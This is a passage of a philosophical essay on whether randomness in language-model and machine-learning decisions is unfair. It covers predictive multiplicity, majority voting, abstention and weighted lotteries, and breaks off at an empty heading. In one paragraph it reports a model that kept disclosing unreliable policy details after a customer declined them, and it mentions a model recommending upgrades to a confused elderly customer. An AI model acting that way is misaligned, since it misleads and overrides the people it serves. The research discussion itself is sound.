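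In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. Suppose a landlord has two tenants who are behind on rent, one because she was in hospital and the other because she spent the money on a holiday. Whether they are alike depends on whether the reasons for the missed payments matter, so the landlord needs a standard for what counts. But that standard also determines how he should treat each tenant, so comparing them adds nothing. Westen concluded that equality "should be banished from moral and legal discourse as an explanatory norm" (quoted in Burton, *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*).

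Creel and Hellman use a similar argument. A tall man and a short woman may make widgets equally well but differ in how well they play basketball. If an algorithm selects only the woman to make widgets, it is worse than it could be at finding widget makers. This is again the complaint about inefficiency, which they have already rejected.

Two runs on an identical input are the hardest case for Westen's objection, because nobody needs a standard to establish that the cases are alike. Any standard that bases the verdict on the facts of the case must give the same verdict both times, since the runs differ only in the random number or the other requests on the server. Westen could point out that calling these differences irrelevant to an eviction is still a value judgment, and a defender of lotteries might even dispute it. But people can agree that they are irrelevant without agreeing about when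 eviction is acceptable.

Westen could also reply that if there is a right answer, one tenant got it and the other didn't. The tenant whose landlord wrongly got "yes" has a complaint about the error, and it would be just as strong if both landlords had got "yes". Comparing the cases helps to reveal the mistake, but it would exist without the comparison. Creel and Hellman likewise note that treating like cases alike would require a tool that misjudged one applicant to misjudge the next one like her. Peters similarly concludes that consistency in courts is valuable only when it promotes just decisions, and that no court should decide a case unjustly to match an earlier one.

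Peters's own definition of justice, however, supports a complaint that needs no comparison with other cases. He holds that a decision is fully just only if it results from correctly weighing all the relevant criteria and no irrelevant ones, so a right outcome reached for the wrong reason is not fully just. If a random number tipped the verdict, even the tenant who rightly kept her home did so partly because of something irrelevant. Peters adds that real decisions can only be more or less just, which fits the range of verdict distributions. When verdicts split 99/1, the facts of the case determine the outcome nearly completely, whereas at 55/45 much depends on chance.

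In the remaining cases, either verdict is defensible. Neither tenant got a wrong answer, so if the difference between them is unjust, the inequality itself must be the injustice. In a later article, Peters describes a principle of equality that avoids Westen's charge of tautology. Under this principle, the fact that one person received a certain treatment is itself a reason to treat a similar person the same way. He had rejected such a principle for court decisions in an earlier article, arguing that applying it leads to contradictions as well as injustice.

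The principle has an odd consequence for a language model. The first verdict sampled on a question would become a reason to give everyone who asked later the same verdict. A company could comply by storing the first answer and returning it whenever someone sent the same text. This would have real advantages, since tenants in identical positions would get identical verdicts and nobody would gain by asking again. But there would still be no reason why the answer was "yes" rather than "no", because the software would have drawn it at random, once for everyone.

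### The same odds or the same outcome

Creel and Hellman write that an algorithm that uses randomness "still is reproducible at a higher level of abstraction". For a language model, this means that the input and configuration fix the probability of each verdict, but not the verdict itself. Landlords who send the same text all face the same 70/30 odds, yet any two of them would get opposite answers 42 per cent of the time.

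People also disagree about whether equality in criminal sentencing requires equal outcomes. *What's Wrong With Sentencing Equality?* (Bierschbach and Bibas, 2016) criticises the effort to equalise outcomes and eliminate variation, whether its source is race, geography or chance. Bierschbach and Bibas consider racial equality crucial, but think this approach mistakes one contestable idea of equality, focused on outputs, for the whole concept, and neglects inputs and processes. Someone defending sampled verdicts could use that criticism to argue that equal odds are enough for equality. But Bierschbach and Bibas also want sentencing to take rehabilitation and procedural justice more seriously, and a random draw does nothing for rehabilitation and may do little for procedural justice.

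Describing a procedure at a higher level can also make almost any decider look consistent. Creel and Hellman do this with an employer who follows her algorithm in some cases and ignores it in others, by counting both the algorithm and the employer as part of the selection procedure. By the same reasoning, a housing official who refuses everyone when he is in a bad mood follows a stable rule, as long as his bad moods come at a steady rate. If such a rule counts as a constraint, hardly any decision is unconstrained. The model does have one advantage over the official, because its random number has no connection with any applicant, while his mood may depend on the applicant's accent.

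Two landlords with the same facts would rarely describe them in the same words, and different wording can change the odds of a given verdict. Identical cases are therefore guaranteed equal odds only when they are described in identical words.

Odds can also be equal however much chance is involved. A model that answers 50/50 on a question gives everyone who sends it the same odds, and so does one that answers 99/1. An objection to the 50/50 model therefore has to rest on something other than unequal odds.

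### Whether a fair decision has to be decisive

Libert and colleagues, whose decisiveness scores appeared earlier, make such an objection. They argue that an AI system must express a coherent policy before anyone can align it with any set of values. A coherent policy, as they define it, gives the same verdict whenever the morally relevant features of a situation are the same. They accept that every system maps each situation to a distribution of verdicts, which is Creel and Hellman's higher level of abstraction, but they require more. They argue that when the odds are near even, nobody can account for the choice on moral grounds, and indistinguishable runs lead to opposite treatment. A model that always waits for a human scores as well on decisiveness as one that always intervenes.

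They present this as a structural requirement that doesn't depend on any moral theory. They acknowledge only one normative commitment, that a model shouldn't choose an option when every stakeholder prefers another that the relevant authorities permit.

Yet decisiveness does rule out some moral views. Suppose a shelter has one bed left and two equally needy applicants, and its considered policy is to choose between them by a fair draw. A model that follows this policy picks each applicant half the time, so its decisiveness is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. Its overall competence score is also 0, because that score is the geometric mean of four components, one of which is 0. The scores are based on behaviour alone, so they cannot distinguish a deliberate lottery from the lack of any policy. Requiring decisiveness here begs the question against lotteries, because it assumes that a good policy must give one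 verdict per situation.

The conflict would disappear if the model always answered "draw lots" and the shelter's staff held the draw. The model would then be perfectly decisive, as it is when it always defers to a human. The score penalises randomness in the model's own choice. None of the three scenarios that Libert and colleagues tested involved dividing a scarce good between people with equal claims. When a model recommends an upgrade to a confused elderly customer in half of its runs, the randomness doesn't make anyone's treatment fairer.

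Libert and colleagues designed the scenarios so that both courses of action are morally defensible. If two runs reach opposite verdicts, neither is wrong on its own, and the only objection is that they differ, which is the purely comparative objection Westen thought empty. A model may also split its choices almost evenly because the reasons are balanced, rather than because it lacks a policy. GPT-5.4 was indecisive about the data policies only while the question was open, much like an adviser who follows reasons wherever they are decisive. But balanced reasons don't fully explain its behavior, because its choices on the open question also changed with the wording.

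Libert and colleagues make the more practical argument that a few observed runs may not represent how a system behaves in use. A model that discloses the information half the time has a one in eight chance of disclosing it in all three of three test runs, and a tester could then easily conclude that it always does. More runs would reveal the true rate, but a particular customer still wouldn't know what to expect.

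They do not recommend training models to raise the score, since the easiest way to raise it may be to hold a firm preference, which could make a model rigid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect decisiveness score on the open question, but it kept disclosing unreliable details about the data policies even when the customer said they would rather read the policy online.

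## The argument from predictive multiplicity

A bank's model may refuse a loan applicant whom another, equally accurate model would have approved. This is called predictive multiplicity, and many machine-learning researchers think it makes the refusal arbitrary. The landlord's tenant seems to have a similar complaint, because another run of the same model might have produced a verdict in her favour.

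### How many decisions depend on the model

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures. Both compare a baseline model, normally the most accurate available, with competitors whose error rates exceed the baseline's by at most a small tolerance ε. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor gives a different decision from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competitor.

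ambiguity = (1/n) Σ_i max_h 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

discrepancy = max_h (1/n) Σ_i 1[h(x_i) ≠ h₀(x_i)]

Here h₀ is the baseline, h ranges over the competitors, x_i is the data on person i, and the bracket equals 1 if h and h₀ disagree about that person and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the position of the maximum. Ambiguity can use a different competitor for each person, whereas discrepancy must use the same competitor for everyone.

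In this invented example, three models decide on ten loan applicants:

| Applicant | Would repay? | Model A (baseline) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | Yes | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 5 | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| 6 | No | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 7 | No | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| 8, 9, 10 | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

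Each model approves five applicants and is wrong about two, so all three are 80 per cent accurate. B disagrees with A about applicants 6 and 7, and C disagrees with A about 4 and 5. With A as the baseline, the discrepancy is therefore 20 per cent and the ambiguity is 40 per cent. With B as the baseline, the discrepancy would be 40 per cent, because B and C disagree about all four of these applicants.

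When two models disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. B and C reach that limit. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. The maximum possible disagreement therefore falls as models become more accurate. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) likewise reports that, in clinical decisions, larger models reduce multiplicity when their extra capacity makes them more accurate.

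Models that predict crime can be about equally accurate and still disagree about many defendants. Marx and colleagues fitted simple linear models to COMPAS, a much-studied American dataset, to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. The best model was wrong about a third of the time. Among competitors within one percentage point of its error rate, they found a discrepancy of 17 per cent and an ambiguity of 44 per cent. Across eight such datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. It can also differ by race. In data on violent crime, it was 72.9 per cent for African Americans and 37.2 per cent for white defendants. A less systematic search through 1,100 models made with standard software found an ambiguity of only 10 per cent in the COMPAS data, so a developer who tries a few variants may miss most of the ambiguity.

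These are worst-case figures, and a person counts towards ambiguity even if only one competitor in a thousand disagrees about her. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how evenly the models split. They retrained the same kind of model many times on random resamples of the training data, and defined self-consistency as the probability that two of the resulting models agree about a person. If B₀ of B models give one answer and B₁ the other, the estimate is:

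SC = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

With many models, of which a share p gives the first answer, self-consistency becomes 1 − 2p(1 − p). This is the formula for repeat agreement, applied to retrained models instead of repeated samples. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, models built from many decision trees, on the COMPAS data. About half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning the models split more evenly than roughly 82/18. For nearly a quarter, it was close to 0.5, so the prediction they received was practically a coin toss.

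Self-consistency also suits language models better than ambiguity does. Ambiguity counts everyone who could have received a different verdict. When a model samples its answers, that includes almost everyone, even people whose verdict comes up 999 times in 1,000.

### The argument and the replies to it

The applicant's complaint can be put as an argument:

1. Several equally good models disagree about you.
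2. Nothing about you, and nothing in the decider's aims, favours the model that refused you over one that would have approved you.
3. The decider owes you a justification for the refusal, and it has to explain why the decision went against you and not in your favour.
4. So the decider has refused you without a justification that you were owed.

One problem is that rival models are too easy to find. Reversing the bank's decision on one applicant in 5,000 produces a model that decides her case the other way and whose accuracy differs by at most 0.02 percentage points. If any rule counts as a model, such a rival exists for every applicant, and the first premise is true of everyone. Marx and colleagues avoid this by admitting only linear models, which cannot easily single out one person, but then the number of people with a complaint depends on which models the researcher admits. The premise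 is more informative when it is stated in terms of self-consistency. An applicant whom half of all retrained models would have approved has a real complaint about luck, which nobody could create by editing one decision. The argument then applies more strongly to some people than to others, and hardly at all to someone whom 99 models in 100 would refuse.

How many people the argument applies to is an empirical question. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a risk-assessment tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009, using data on more than 17,500 releases. They extended self-consistency to sets of equally good models and calculated the lowest average agreement such a set could have. The models they found agreed much more than that.

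The second premise conflicts with Creel and Hellman's account of arbitrariness, on which a decision is arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decider's aims badly. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Creel co-wrote, concludes that a model from the equally good set cannot be arbitrary in this sense. A shopper needs a reason to buy a tin of tomatoes, but not to take one tin rather than the identical one beside it. Jain and colleagues still think that relying on a single model can be unfair for other reasons, such as its repeated use at scale. The comparison with tins also leaves out the loan applicant. The bank may not care which of two equally profitable models it uses, but the applicant is asking about a choice that decides whether she gets the loan.

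Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use the decider's own standards to argue for the applicant. Suppose a bank has committed itself to refusing anyone whose risk of default, given the facts about her, is above 20 per cent. The bank can't observe that risk and has to estimate it. If models with equal empirical and theoretical support disagree about whether an applicant's risk is above 20 per cent, the bank doesn't know that its own rule requires a refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues think such a conflict can be enough to overturn the decision. But it counts equally against an approval, since it shows only that the estimate is unreliable. To get the refusal overturned, the applicant also needs a presumption in her favour. She probably doesn't have one, unlike a student accused of cheating, whom a school shouldn't punish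 if it can't show that the student is guilty.

The most serious reply draws on *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), which suggests that people should justify and evaluate policies rather than single actions. On this view, the bank owes applicants a good procedure, and if no available procedure is better, it has nothing more to explain. Many ordinary decisions work this way. For example, a candidate who misses the pass mark by one point gets no explanation beyond the rule, although she might have passed a slightly different exam.

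The same work concedes that the policy view has a limit. A policy of acting on predictions is good if the predictions match what happens across many cases, but someone who makes only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, can't safely assume that they will. A landlord with one tenant is in that position, but the company behind the model, which answers a great many people, is not. It also matters whether the person affected has other opportunities. A tenant has only one home to lose, whereas job seekers apply to many companies, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey, suggests that some arbitrariness may be acceptable in hiring for that reason.

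### From training to sampling

Software gets its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Changing the seed when training a model can change its decisions about particular people, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* compares this to a coin flip by the developer that stays embedded in the model. A language model also uses random numbers each time it answers. As with the bank, an accident decides the tenant's case. The claim that nothing selects the outcome is even harder to deny here, because a developer might have a reason to prefer one model to another, but nobody has a reason to prefer one random number to another.

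The comparison is less exact on accuracy. In the table, B and C each passed the same accuracy test as A. When a language model answers "no" in 5 per cent of its runs, nobody has tested those runs as a separate adviser, and if the model is any good, an adviser who always gave its rarer verdict would do badly. So a tenant who gets the verdict that comes up 95 per cent of the time can't complain that an equally good judge would have sided with her. A tenant who gets the 5 per cent verdict has a better complaint, that nearly all the model's answers favoured her and the landlord happened to see one that didn't.

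The two cases are formally alike if we imagine an operator fixing the random numbers for every question in advance. Each set of random numbers would then produce a deterministic model of about the same accuracy, and sampling would amount to picking one of these models at random. But in the earlier 70/30 illustration, all of these models would do clearly worse than one that always gives the likelier verdict. The bank can defend itself by pointing out that it had nothing better than A, B or C, whereas the landlord could have got something better by asking a few more times.

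That advantage shrinks as the split approaches 50/50, and if both verdicts are defensible, it disappears, because neither is more accurate.

The effects of chance in training also persist each time a model is used. If the bank uses model A, it will refuse applicant 5 every time she applies with the same data, and anyone else with that data. By contrast, the landlord can sample a verdict again, which makes it easy for him to check an answer but just as easy to discard one he doesn't like.

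### Taking a vote

The obvious way to reduce the role of chance is to ask several times and take the majority answer. If the model gives "yes" with probability 0.6, the probability that at least 8 of 15 samples are "yes" is:

Σ_{k=8}^{15} C(15, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(15−k) ≈ 0.79

C(15, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the 15 samples are "yes". The table gives the chance that a vote returns the likelier verdict:

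| Split | 1 sample | 3 samples | 15 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 57% | 65% | 84% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 65% | 79% | 98% |
| 70/30 | 70% | 78% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Majority voting works well on lopsided questions, where chance already mattered least. If a model splits 60/40 on a question, two landlords who each take the majority of 15 answers will still get opposite verdicts about a third of the time, compared with 48 per cent if each asks once. Cooper and colleagues similarly point out that a majority vote among retrained models can't remove arbitrariness from a case on which the models split evenly.

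With enough samples, a majority vote nearly always returns the model's likelier verdict, but that verdict may be wrong. Fifteen samples from one model share its mistakes, unlike fifteen jurors with different experiences. If the model gives the wrong verdict 60 per cent of the time, a single sample has a 40 per cent chance of being right, while a majority vote of 15 has only a 21 per cent chance.

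The result of the vote also still depends on accidents of training. If the company had trained the model on slightly different data, the split might have been 45/55, and the same vote would tend to give the other answer. Likewise, a majority vote among loan models A, B and C gives the same decisions as model A, so applicant 5 is still refused, though she would have repaid. The bank can now tell her that two of the three models rejected her, but it has learned nothing new about her.

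The landlord would be in the same position if he told his tenant that nine of fifteen answers favoured eviction. That count has nothing to do with her arrears, her lease or where she would go. It may be evidence that good reasons exist, much as a patient can sensibly trust the treatment most doctors recommend without knowing why. But the patient can ask one of the doctors to explain, whereas the landlord would have to read the answers and judge whether the arguments for eviction are any good. If they are, they justify the verdict whether nine samples gave them or only two.

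Averaging the scores of several models has the same weakness. Singh and Castillo add that combining models makes the result harder to interpret, which matters when staff have to explain a prisoner's risk level.

### Declining to answer

Cooper and colleagues' system trains many models and computes a self-consistency score for each person. It returns the majority answer if the score reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains. They use a threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to a split of about 85/15. Someone could apply the same rule to a language model. With 15 samples, a 13–2 vote scores 0.752 and passes, while a 12–3 vote scores 0.657 and fails. The rule would return an answer about 96 per cent of the time on a question where the model splits 95/5, but less than 3 per cent of the time where it splits 60/40. An ordinary majority vote would always produce a verdict in both cases.

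The system tends to decline the cases that the models more often get wrong. On a standard benchmark called Old Adult, individual random forests were wrong 17 per cent of the time. When the system could abstain, it was wrong about 8 per cent of the people it still classified. The models had been wrong about close to 40 per cent of the people it declined to classify.

But someone still has to decide the declined cases, and there can be many. With random forests on the COMPAS data, the rule would decline almost half. A stricter rule would abstain whenever any equally good model disagrees, and *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the abstention rate would then equal the ambiguity. In the loan example, the bank would have to decide four out of ten applications some other way. Cooper and colleagues reduced abstentions by averaging models before checking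 their agreement, but this increased errors. Abstention can also affect one group more than another, although they rarely saw this.

Withholding a verdict seems to do less harm in moral advice than in a court or a bank. A landlord who learns that the model's answers are divided, and reads the best argument on each side, loses only a verdict that the model had little basis for giving. He still has to decide, but the reasons will be his own, and he can give them to the tenant.

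### Adding a criterion

A developer can also choose among equally accurate models by a further standard, such as the smallest gap in accuracy between racial groups. Marx and colleagues support this if the standard is a real goal and not just a tie-breaker. However, several models often still qualify. When they applied that standard to the COMPAS models, 102 competing models were still within one per cent of the best result. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites work by Ganesh that reaches a similar conclusion about deep learning, where models have so many adjustable parameters that extra requirements do not resolve the multiplicity.

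Singh and Castillo propose assigning each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally good models gives, and they find this an effective way to deal with the arbitrariness. It gives people the benefit of the doubt, which is a reason that a prison can state openly and that doesn't depend on which model it happened to train. But it also gives a low rating to more people who will reoffend than any one of the models alone would. External audits had already criticised RisCanvi for missing too many reoffenders.

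The policy also works only if the favourable decision isn't scarce. Low risk scores aren't scarce, because every prisoner can have one. In the loan example, the policy would approve applicants 1 to 7 and still be 80 per cent accurate, but a bank with money for only five loans couldn't follow it.

The landlord could adopt a version of it by evicting only if every answer is "yes". If each answer had a 70 per cent chance of being "yes", 15 answers would all be "yes" only about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent, they would all be "yes" 86 per cent of the time. He would need to fix the number of samples in advance, because if he kept asking, a "no" would eventually turn up on almost any question. The presumption against taking someone's home justifies such a rule, and disagreement among the samples only determines when to apply it.

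### People whom none of the good models choose

Only people whom some rival model would have chosen can use the argument from multiplicity. Jain and colleagues show that this can exclude those with the most to complain about. They study the allocation of scarce goods, where many allocations are usually equally good, meaning that they give places to the same number of qualified people. They call this allocation multiplicity. For example, if 25 applicants are qualified for 10 jobs, an employer can fill the jobs with qualified people in over 3.2 million ways.

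Their case study simulated a hospital with limited places in a care programme, using realistic patient data. They generated near-optimal models in four ways, for instance by retraining on resampled data or changing the input features, and each model gave places to the patients with the highest predictions. In one setup, 320 of 1,000 patients were qualified and there were 250 places. Depending on the method, 10 to 30 per cent of the qualified patients never got a place under any of the models. About 87 per cent of places went to qualified patients, so roughly 102 of the 320, or 32 per cent, missed out in any single allocation. With the method that produced the 30 per cent figure, nearly all the qualified patients who missed out under one model therefore missed out under all of them.

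These patients can't say that another good model would have picked them, yet they were just as qualified as many who got in. Averaging the models didn't help either, because it selected an older group of patients than a random draw from all the equally good allocations would have. Jain and colleagues had more success with a partial lottery, in which the top-scoring patients got three quarters of the places and a weighted draw among the next-highest scorers settled the rest. This spread places more widely but lowered the share going to qualified patients by about 1 per cent.

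Their comparison relies on hindsight. The full set of equally good allocations includes any that turn out to contain enough qualified people, but the hospital doesn't know who is qualified when it decides. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these allocations may be hard to find with the information available. A patient whom every model ranks low may have a complaint about the data the hospital collects rather than about its choice of model.

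Repeated sampling from one language model has the same limit. Its results vary only where training has left the odds fairly even. An applicant whom the model would shortlist once in 10,000 runs gains almost nothing from the randomness, however well qualified she is.

### Whether the accident reaches the decision

This matters to the person only if the output changes what happens to her. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained one model on one year of past applications and another on two years, and the two were about equally good at predicting admission. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, and the officers didn't know which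 model it came from.

The scores differed for 73.2 per cent of applicants, by an average of 1.5 points across the whole pool. Where they differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues conclude that disagreement between the models did not lead to arbitrary admissions decisions.

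The result is a little less reassuring than it looks, because the data are compatible with an effect of up to about one percentage point. Only 5.44 per cent of all applicants got in, and about 4 per cent of those shown with the lower of two conflicting scores, so an effect of that size would improve the latter group's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether the officers largely ignored the scores or relied on them but discounted small differences.

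The setting probably helped, because officers read essays and recommendation letters alongside the score, which the university presented as a rough signal and never used as a cutoff. Lee and colleagues warn that decisions may follow the output more closely where reviewers have less expertise or discretion. The landlord may have no other adviser, and he gets a verdict, often with an argument for it, rather than a score to read alongside other documents. Researchers could use the same design to test how much such a verdict sways people, by randomly showing each person one of two opposite verdicts that a model gave on the same case.

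## What makes a lottery fair

The tenant complains that nothing about her explains why the landlord got a "yes". Anyone who loses a coin toss could say the same, yet people sometimes toss a coin because the result doesn't depend on anything about them. *On Fair Lotteries* (Stone, 2008) opens with James Watson and Francis Crick, who tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on their paper about DNA. Nothing about Crick explains why he came second, but it is hard to see how the toss wronged him.

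Philosophers disagree about why a draw can be fair. Some think it gives the losers something of value, namely a chance of winning. Others think it is fair because it stops the decider from passing people over for bad reasons. Both sides favour a draw when everyone's case is equally strong, but they disagree about whether to hold one when someone's case is stronger.

### Claims and chances

In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), John Broome asked when fairness requires a random choice and argued that utilitarianism gives an inadequate answer. In *Fairness* (1990), he developed the view that chances have value for the losers.

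Broome's theory distinguishes claims from two other kinds of moral reason. Benefits can be added up, and the greater total wins. Rights settle a question without weighing. For example, a hospital may not take a sleeping patient's liver, even if another patient would benefit more from it. A claim is a reason why someone owes a good to a particular person, perhaps because she needs it, deserves it or has an agreement to receive it. A claim outweighed by a stronger one still counts for something. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

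Money is easy to divide in proportion to the strength of people's claims. Hooker (2005), in a paper also called *Fairness*, imagines that Joe has agreed to pay Jack £400 and Jill £800 but has only £600. Jill's claim is twice as strong as Jack's, so Joe should pay her £400 and him £200.

A kidney can't be divided between patients. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) gives the example of two patients who need the same kidney, have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way. If the hospital simply picks one of them, it overrides the other's claim. If it draws lots, the loser still goes without a kidney, but she had a 50 per cent chance of getting one. Broome calls this chance a "surrogate satisfaction" of her claim. Because it is only a substitute, some unfairness remains, but he thinks there is less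 than if the hospital had simply picked the other patient.

The hospital could also treat the patients equally by throwing the kidney away. Broome accepts that this would be perfectly fair, because he thinks fairness concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Hooker objects that if he promised Jack and Jill £50 each and then burned the money, he would have treated them equally but not fairly. *Treating Broome Fairly*, a defence of Broome's theory, replies that the duty to satisfy claims has a different basis from the duty to treat equal claims equally. On this view, the hospital would do wrong by wasting the kidney, but it wouldn't be unfair to either patient.

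Holding a lottery may be wrong even if it would be fair, because other considerations can also outweigh fairness in Broome's narrow sense. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, discusses a rescuer who can save either five people or one. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good overrides fairness.

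Hooker agrees that people with equal claims to an indivisible good should have equal chances, but he has a simpler explanation. In his view, they would ideally all get the same amount, and equal chances are the best substitute when that is impossible or would require too great a sacrifice. His explanation doesn't require claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength, which matters when one claim is stronger than another.

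### When one claim is slightly stronger

If the doctors judge that one of the two patients needs the kidney slightly more, Hooker would give it to her, and the other patient's chance would fall from 50 per cent to zero. Broome finds it implausible that fairness should leave people with "no chance at all when their claims fall only a little below equality". He proposes a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance rises with the strength of her claim.

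A sharp cutoff is sometimes reasonable: an election candidate who wins by one vote, for example, gets the whole seat. Giving the kidney to someone with a slightly weaker claim is also hardly worse overall than giving it to someone with a slightly stronger one, even though the patient's chances jump at the cutoff. But for the patient, a 50 per cent chance of a transplant is a lot to lose over a difference the doctors might have judged the other way on another day.

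Jain and colleagues turn Broome's proposal into two conditions:

- People with stronger claims must have a greater chance.
- Stronger claims must not completely override weaker ones, so everyone with a claim must have some chance.

Their simplest method of meeting both conditions is to divide each person's claim by the sum of all the claims:

w_i = c_i / Σ_j c_j

Here c_i is the strength of person i's claim on a scale from 0 to 1, and w_i is her chance of winning. If there are several goods, the hospital draws one winner, removes her and recalculates the chances for the next draw. With claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the method works out as follows:

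| Patient | Claim | Weighted draw, one kidney | Weighted draw, two kidneys | Equal draw, one kidney | Strongest claim wins, one kidney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50% | 83.9% | 33.3% | 100% |
| B | 0.3 | 30% | 67.5% | 33.3% | 0% |
| C | 0.2 | 20% | 48.6% | 33.3% | 0% |

An equal draw fails the condition that stronger claims bring better chances. Giving the kidney to A outright also fails this condition, because it ignores the difference between B's and C's claims, and it fails the other condition because it overrides both of those claims.

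With two kidneys, the patients' chances are proportional to the strength of their claims in each round but not overall. A's claim is two and a half times as strong as C's, but her chance of a transplant is only about 1.7 times as high. Exact proportionality would require giving A, B and C chances of 100, 60 and 40 per cent, which would guarantee A a kidney.

The two conditions are much looser than the formula. Chances of 98, 1.5 and 0.5 per cent meet them, and so do chances of 34, 33.5 and 32.5 per cent. A hospital could therefore satisfy both and still give the weaker claimants almost no chance.

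The formula, however, requires more precise measurements than doctors usually have. If doctors added 0.5 to every score, the order of the patients and the gaps between their scores would stay the same, but their chances of getting a single kidney would change from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 40, 32 and 28. A proportional lottery therefore needs a scale on which it makes sense to call one claim twice as strong as another. Doctors can often tell which patient needs a kidney more, but they find it much harder to say how many times more.

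Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers, including James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood, reject the whole approach because claims are hard to compare, but reply that utilitarian and rights-based methods face the same difficulty. This reply is only partly convincing, since a rule that gives the kidney to the strongest claimant needs only a ranking of claims, not the ratios between them. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also argue that weighted lotteries for indivisible goods are unacceptable. Sharadin rejects this objection in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*.

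### A life against a finger

Hooker's main objection to weighted lotteries is that a very weak claim can beat a very strong one. Suppose one person needs a dose of medicine to save her life, another needs it to save his little finger, and the dose is useless if divided. If a life is about a thousand times more important than a finger, the person with the injured finger wins a weighted lottery about once in a thousand draws. Hooker asks how it could be right to take any such risk. In another of his examples, one person is four times as deserving as another, so the less deserving person wins 20 per cent of the time. In both cases, Hooker thinks it would be completely fair to let the stronger claim win.

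Broome could answer as he does in the case of the five and the one. The person with the injured finger has a complaint of unfairness if he gets no chance, but the complaint is tiny, and the good of saving a life easily overrides it. The example can't refute this answer on its own, because a tiny complaint is hard to distinguish from no complaint.

The example about desert is harder for Broome, since a claim a quarter as strong as its rival isn't negligible. But Hooker also points out that people often reward desert on a winner-takes-all basis, as when the best candidate gets the job, and that whether they should do so presumably depends on prior agreements. Readers may find the 80/20 lottery absurd because they assume such an agreement is in place.

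A calculation helps to show what a weighted lottery costs. Let the two claims add up to 1, with the stronger one equal to p. The weaker claimant wins with probability 1 − p, and the claim that goes unsatisfied is then stronger than hers by 2p − 1. On average, the loss compared with always choosing the stronger claim is:

(1 − p)(2p − 1)

| Strength of the two claims | Chance that the weaker wins | Gap between the claims | Average loss |
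|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 48% | 0.04 | 0.019 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.001 |

The average loss is greatest when one claim is three times as strong as the other. It is very small when a life is weighed against a finger, but that average includes the rare draw in which someone dies so that another person can keep a finger. When the claims are nearly equal, the average loss is small and no draw has a terrible outcome, because the kidney goes to someone with a strong claim either way.

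This suggests limiting the draw to people whose claims are close to the cutoff. Those with clearly stronger claims would get the good without a draw, and those with clearly weaker claims wouldn't enter. The partial lottery in the hospital simulation described earlier worked roughly like this. Broome's argument about claims "a little below equality" supports such a draw, which would exclude the person with the injured finger.

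The restriction's drawback is that it abandons the condition that everyone with a claim must have some chance. It also moves the sharp drop without removing it, because someone just inside the range for the draw might have a 20 per cent chance, while someone with an almost identical claim just outside it has none.

One way to avoid the drop is to count only the part of each claim above a threshold t:

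w_i = (c_i − t) / Σ_j (c_j − t)

The sum includes only people whose claims exceed the threshold t. If t is 0.15, claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give chances of about 64, 27 and 9 per cent. A fourth patient with a claim of 0.16 would have a chance of about 2 per cent, so she would lose very little by falling just below the threshold. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, because Broome's theory doesn't set one.

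Uncertainty about the claims may also seem to support drawing lots. Jain and colleagues point out that an algorithm often can't separate people using the data it has. In New Adult, a standard dataset on incomes, 95 per cent of people have recorded features shared by both high and low earners in the data. An allocator who always picks the highest predicted claim therefore commits to the algorithm's mistakes.

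But uncertainty alone doesn't favour a draw. If A probably has the stronger claim, a draw weighted by the probabilities is right less often than simply choosing A, just as a single sampled verdict was right less often than the likelier one. Uncertainty makes a draw less objectionable, since the apparent difference between the patients may not be real, but holding one still needs another reason, such as B's claim to a chance.

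### Keeping bad reasons out

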